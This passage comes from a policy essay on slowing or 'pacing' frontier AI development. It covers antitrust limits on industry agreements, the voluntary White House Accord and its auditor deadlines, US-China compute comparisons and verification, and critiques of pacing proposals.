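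One expert doubted that courts may weigh safety against lost competition at all, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case about the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Court rejected that defence. An agreement between AI companies to slow development would rest on a similar argument. A law that imposed the same limit on every company would largely avoid the problem, because each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its rivals.

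### The White House Accord

The US government has so far chosen voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, so the Accord isn't only about systems that surpass people. According to Amodei, it advocates industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators.

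Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

All of this is voluntary, and neither deadline limits how fast a company may develop AI. The auditors could still help with a later slowdown if companies disclose to them how they use their computing power. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor and showing it only finished models, but this would not make any promise about the pace of development easier to check.

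### China and verification

An American slowdown would also slow China to some extent, because Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones (a technique called distillation) and adopt American research methods. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead in capabilities at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely. It expects a slowdown by the United States alone to gain at most about a year, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

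Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic about the US acting alone. He argues that America's most important advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that a few months' lead in research matters less. A slower pace would also give companies time to protect their models, which China could otherwise steal to erase the lead. Pacing might cause little extra delay, because accidents have already forced OpenAI to pause training and cancel a release.

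However, whether the United States could keep its lead depends on how strict the limit is. Parrack estimates that one leading American lab has 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. If the Chinese lab used half its computing power for research, the American lab could match it by using about 14% of its own. Larsen and Dean's 15% cap would therefore leave the two almost level, and the Chinese lab could move ahead in research by using a larger share. It could do so more easily if China pooled the computing power of several labs, an objection Parrack considers.

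An agreement with China would need stronger checks than a domestic rule. American regulators can put auditors in company offices, protect whistleblowers and fine executives. They couldn't rely on any of that in China, where the government might help to hide a violation. The AI Futures Project therefore wants hardware that can verify how data centres are used, including devices that monitor their network traffic. It also worries about "dark compute", meaning chips that are not monitored under the agreement.

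A long international slowdown has a further danger. If companies kept buying chips but couldn't use them for research, they would have an enormous reserve when the agreement ended, and progress could then be faster than if nobody had slowed down. So far the US and Chinese governments have done much less than agree to a slowdown. Amodei credits the White House with steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

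### Too weak, unworkable or harmful

Häggström compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he thought Amodei wanted to slow to 50, but after reading the November essay he revised that to 85. Häggström himself wants to stop the car. The modelled delays support his view that the current proposals would slow development only slightly, though whether a few months would help depends on what researchers could do in that time.

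Others doubt that pacing can work as a policy. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what the word means in practice, so opponents attack things that supporters don't want and supporters promise benefits that may never come. He expects governments to try it anyway, and fears they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has prepared a better one. The detailed proposals for waiting periods and caps partly answer him, but developers would still have to agree on one. Altman has gone over three industry proposals with OpenAI's staff, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that the company will soon discover how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree.

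Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that an unregulated race for market share is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially on the advice of the company he thinks is winning. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the same company's legislative plans had a "chilly reception" elsewhere. Karpf's objection is a good reason to prefer limits that a government sets and outsiders check, but it counts against a private agreement more than against pacing itself.

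Finally, slowing down could do harm. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress depends on a surge of investment that would be hard to restart if it stopped. On this view, a pause would probably lead to a long slump, and never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Few people would accept the claim about extinction without an estimate of that risk. The point about investment is harder to dismiss, and it applies to long delays as well as pauses. If Anthropic's next models arrived a year late, it would still have to pay for the computing power it has promised to buy, even if every rival was late too.
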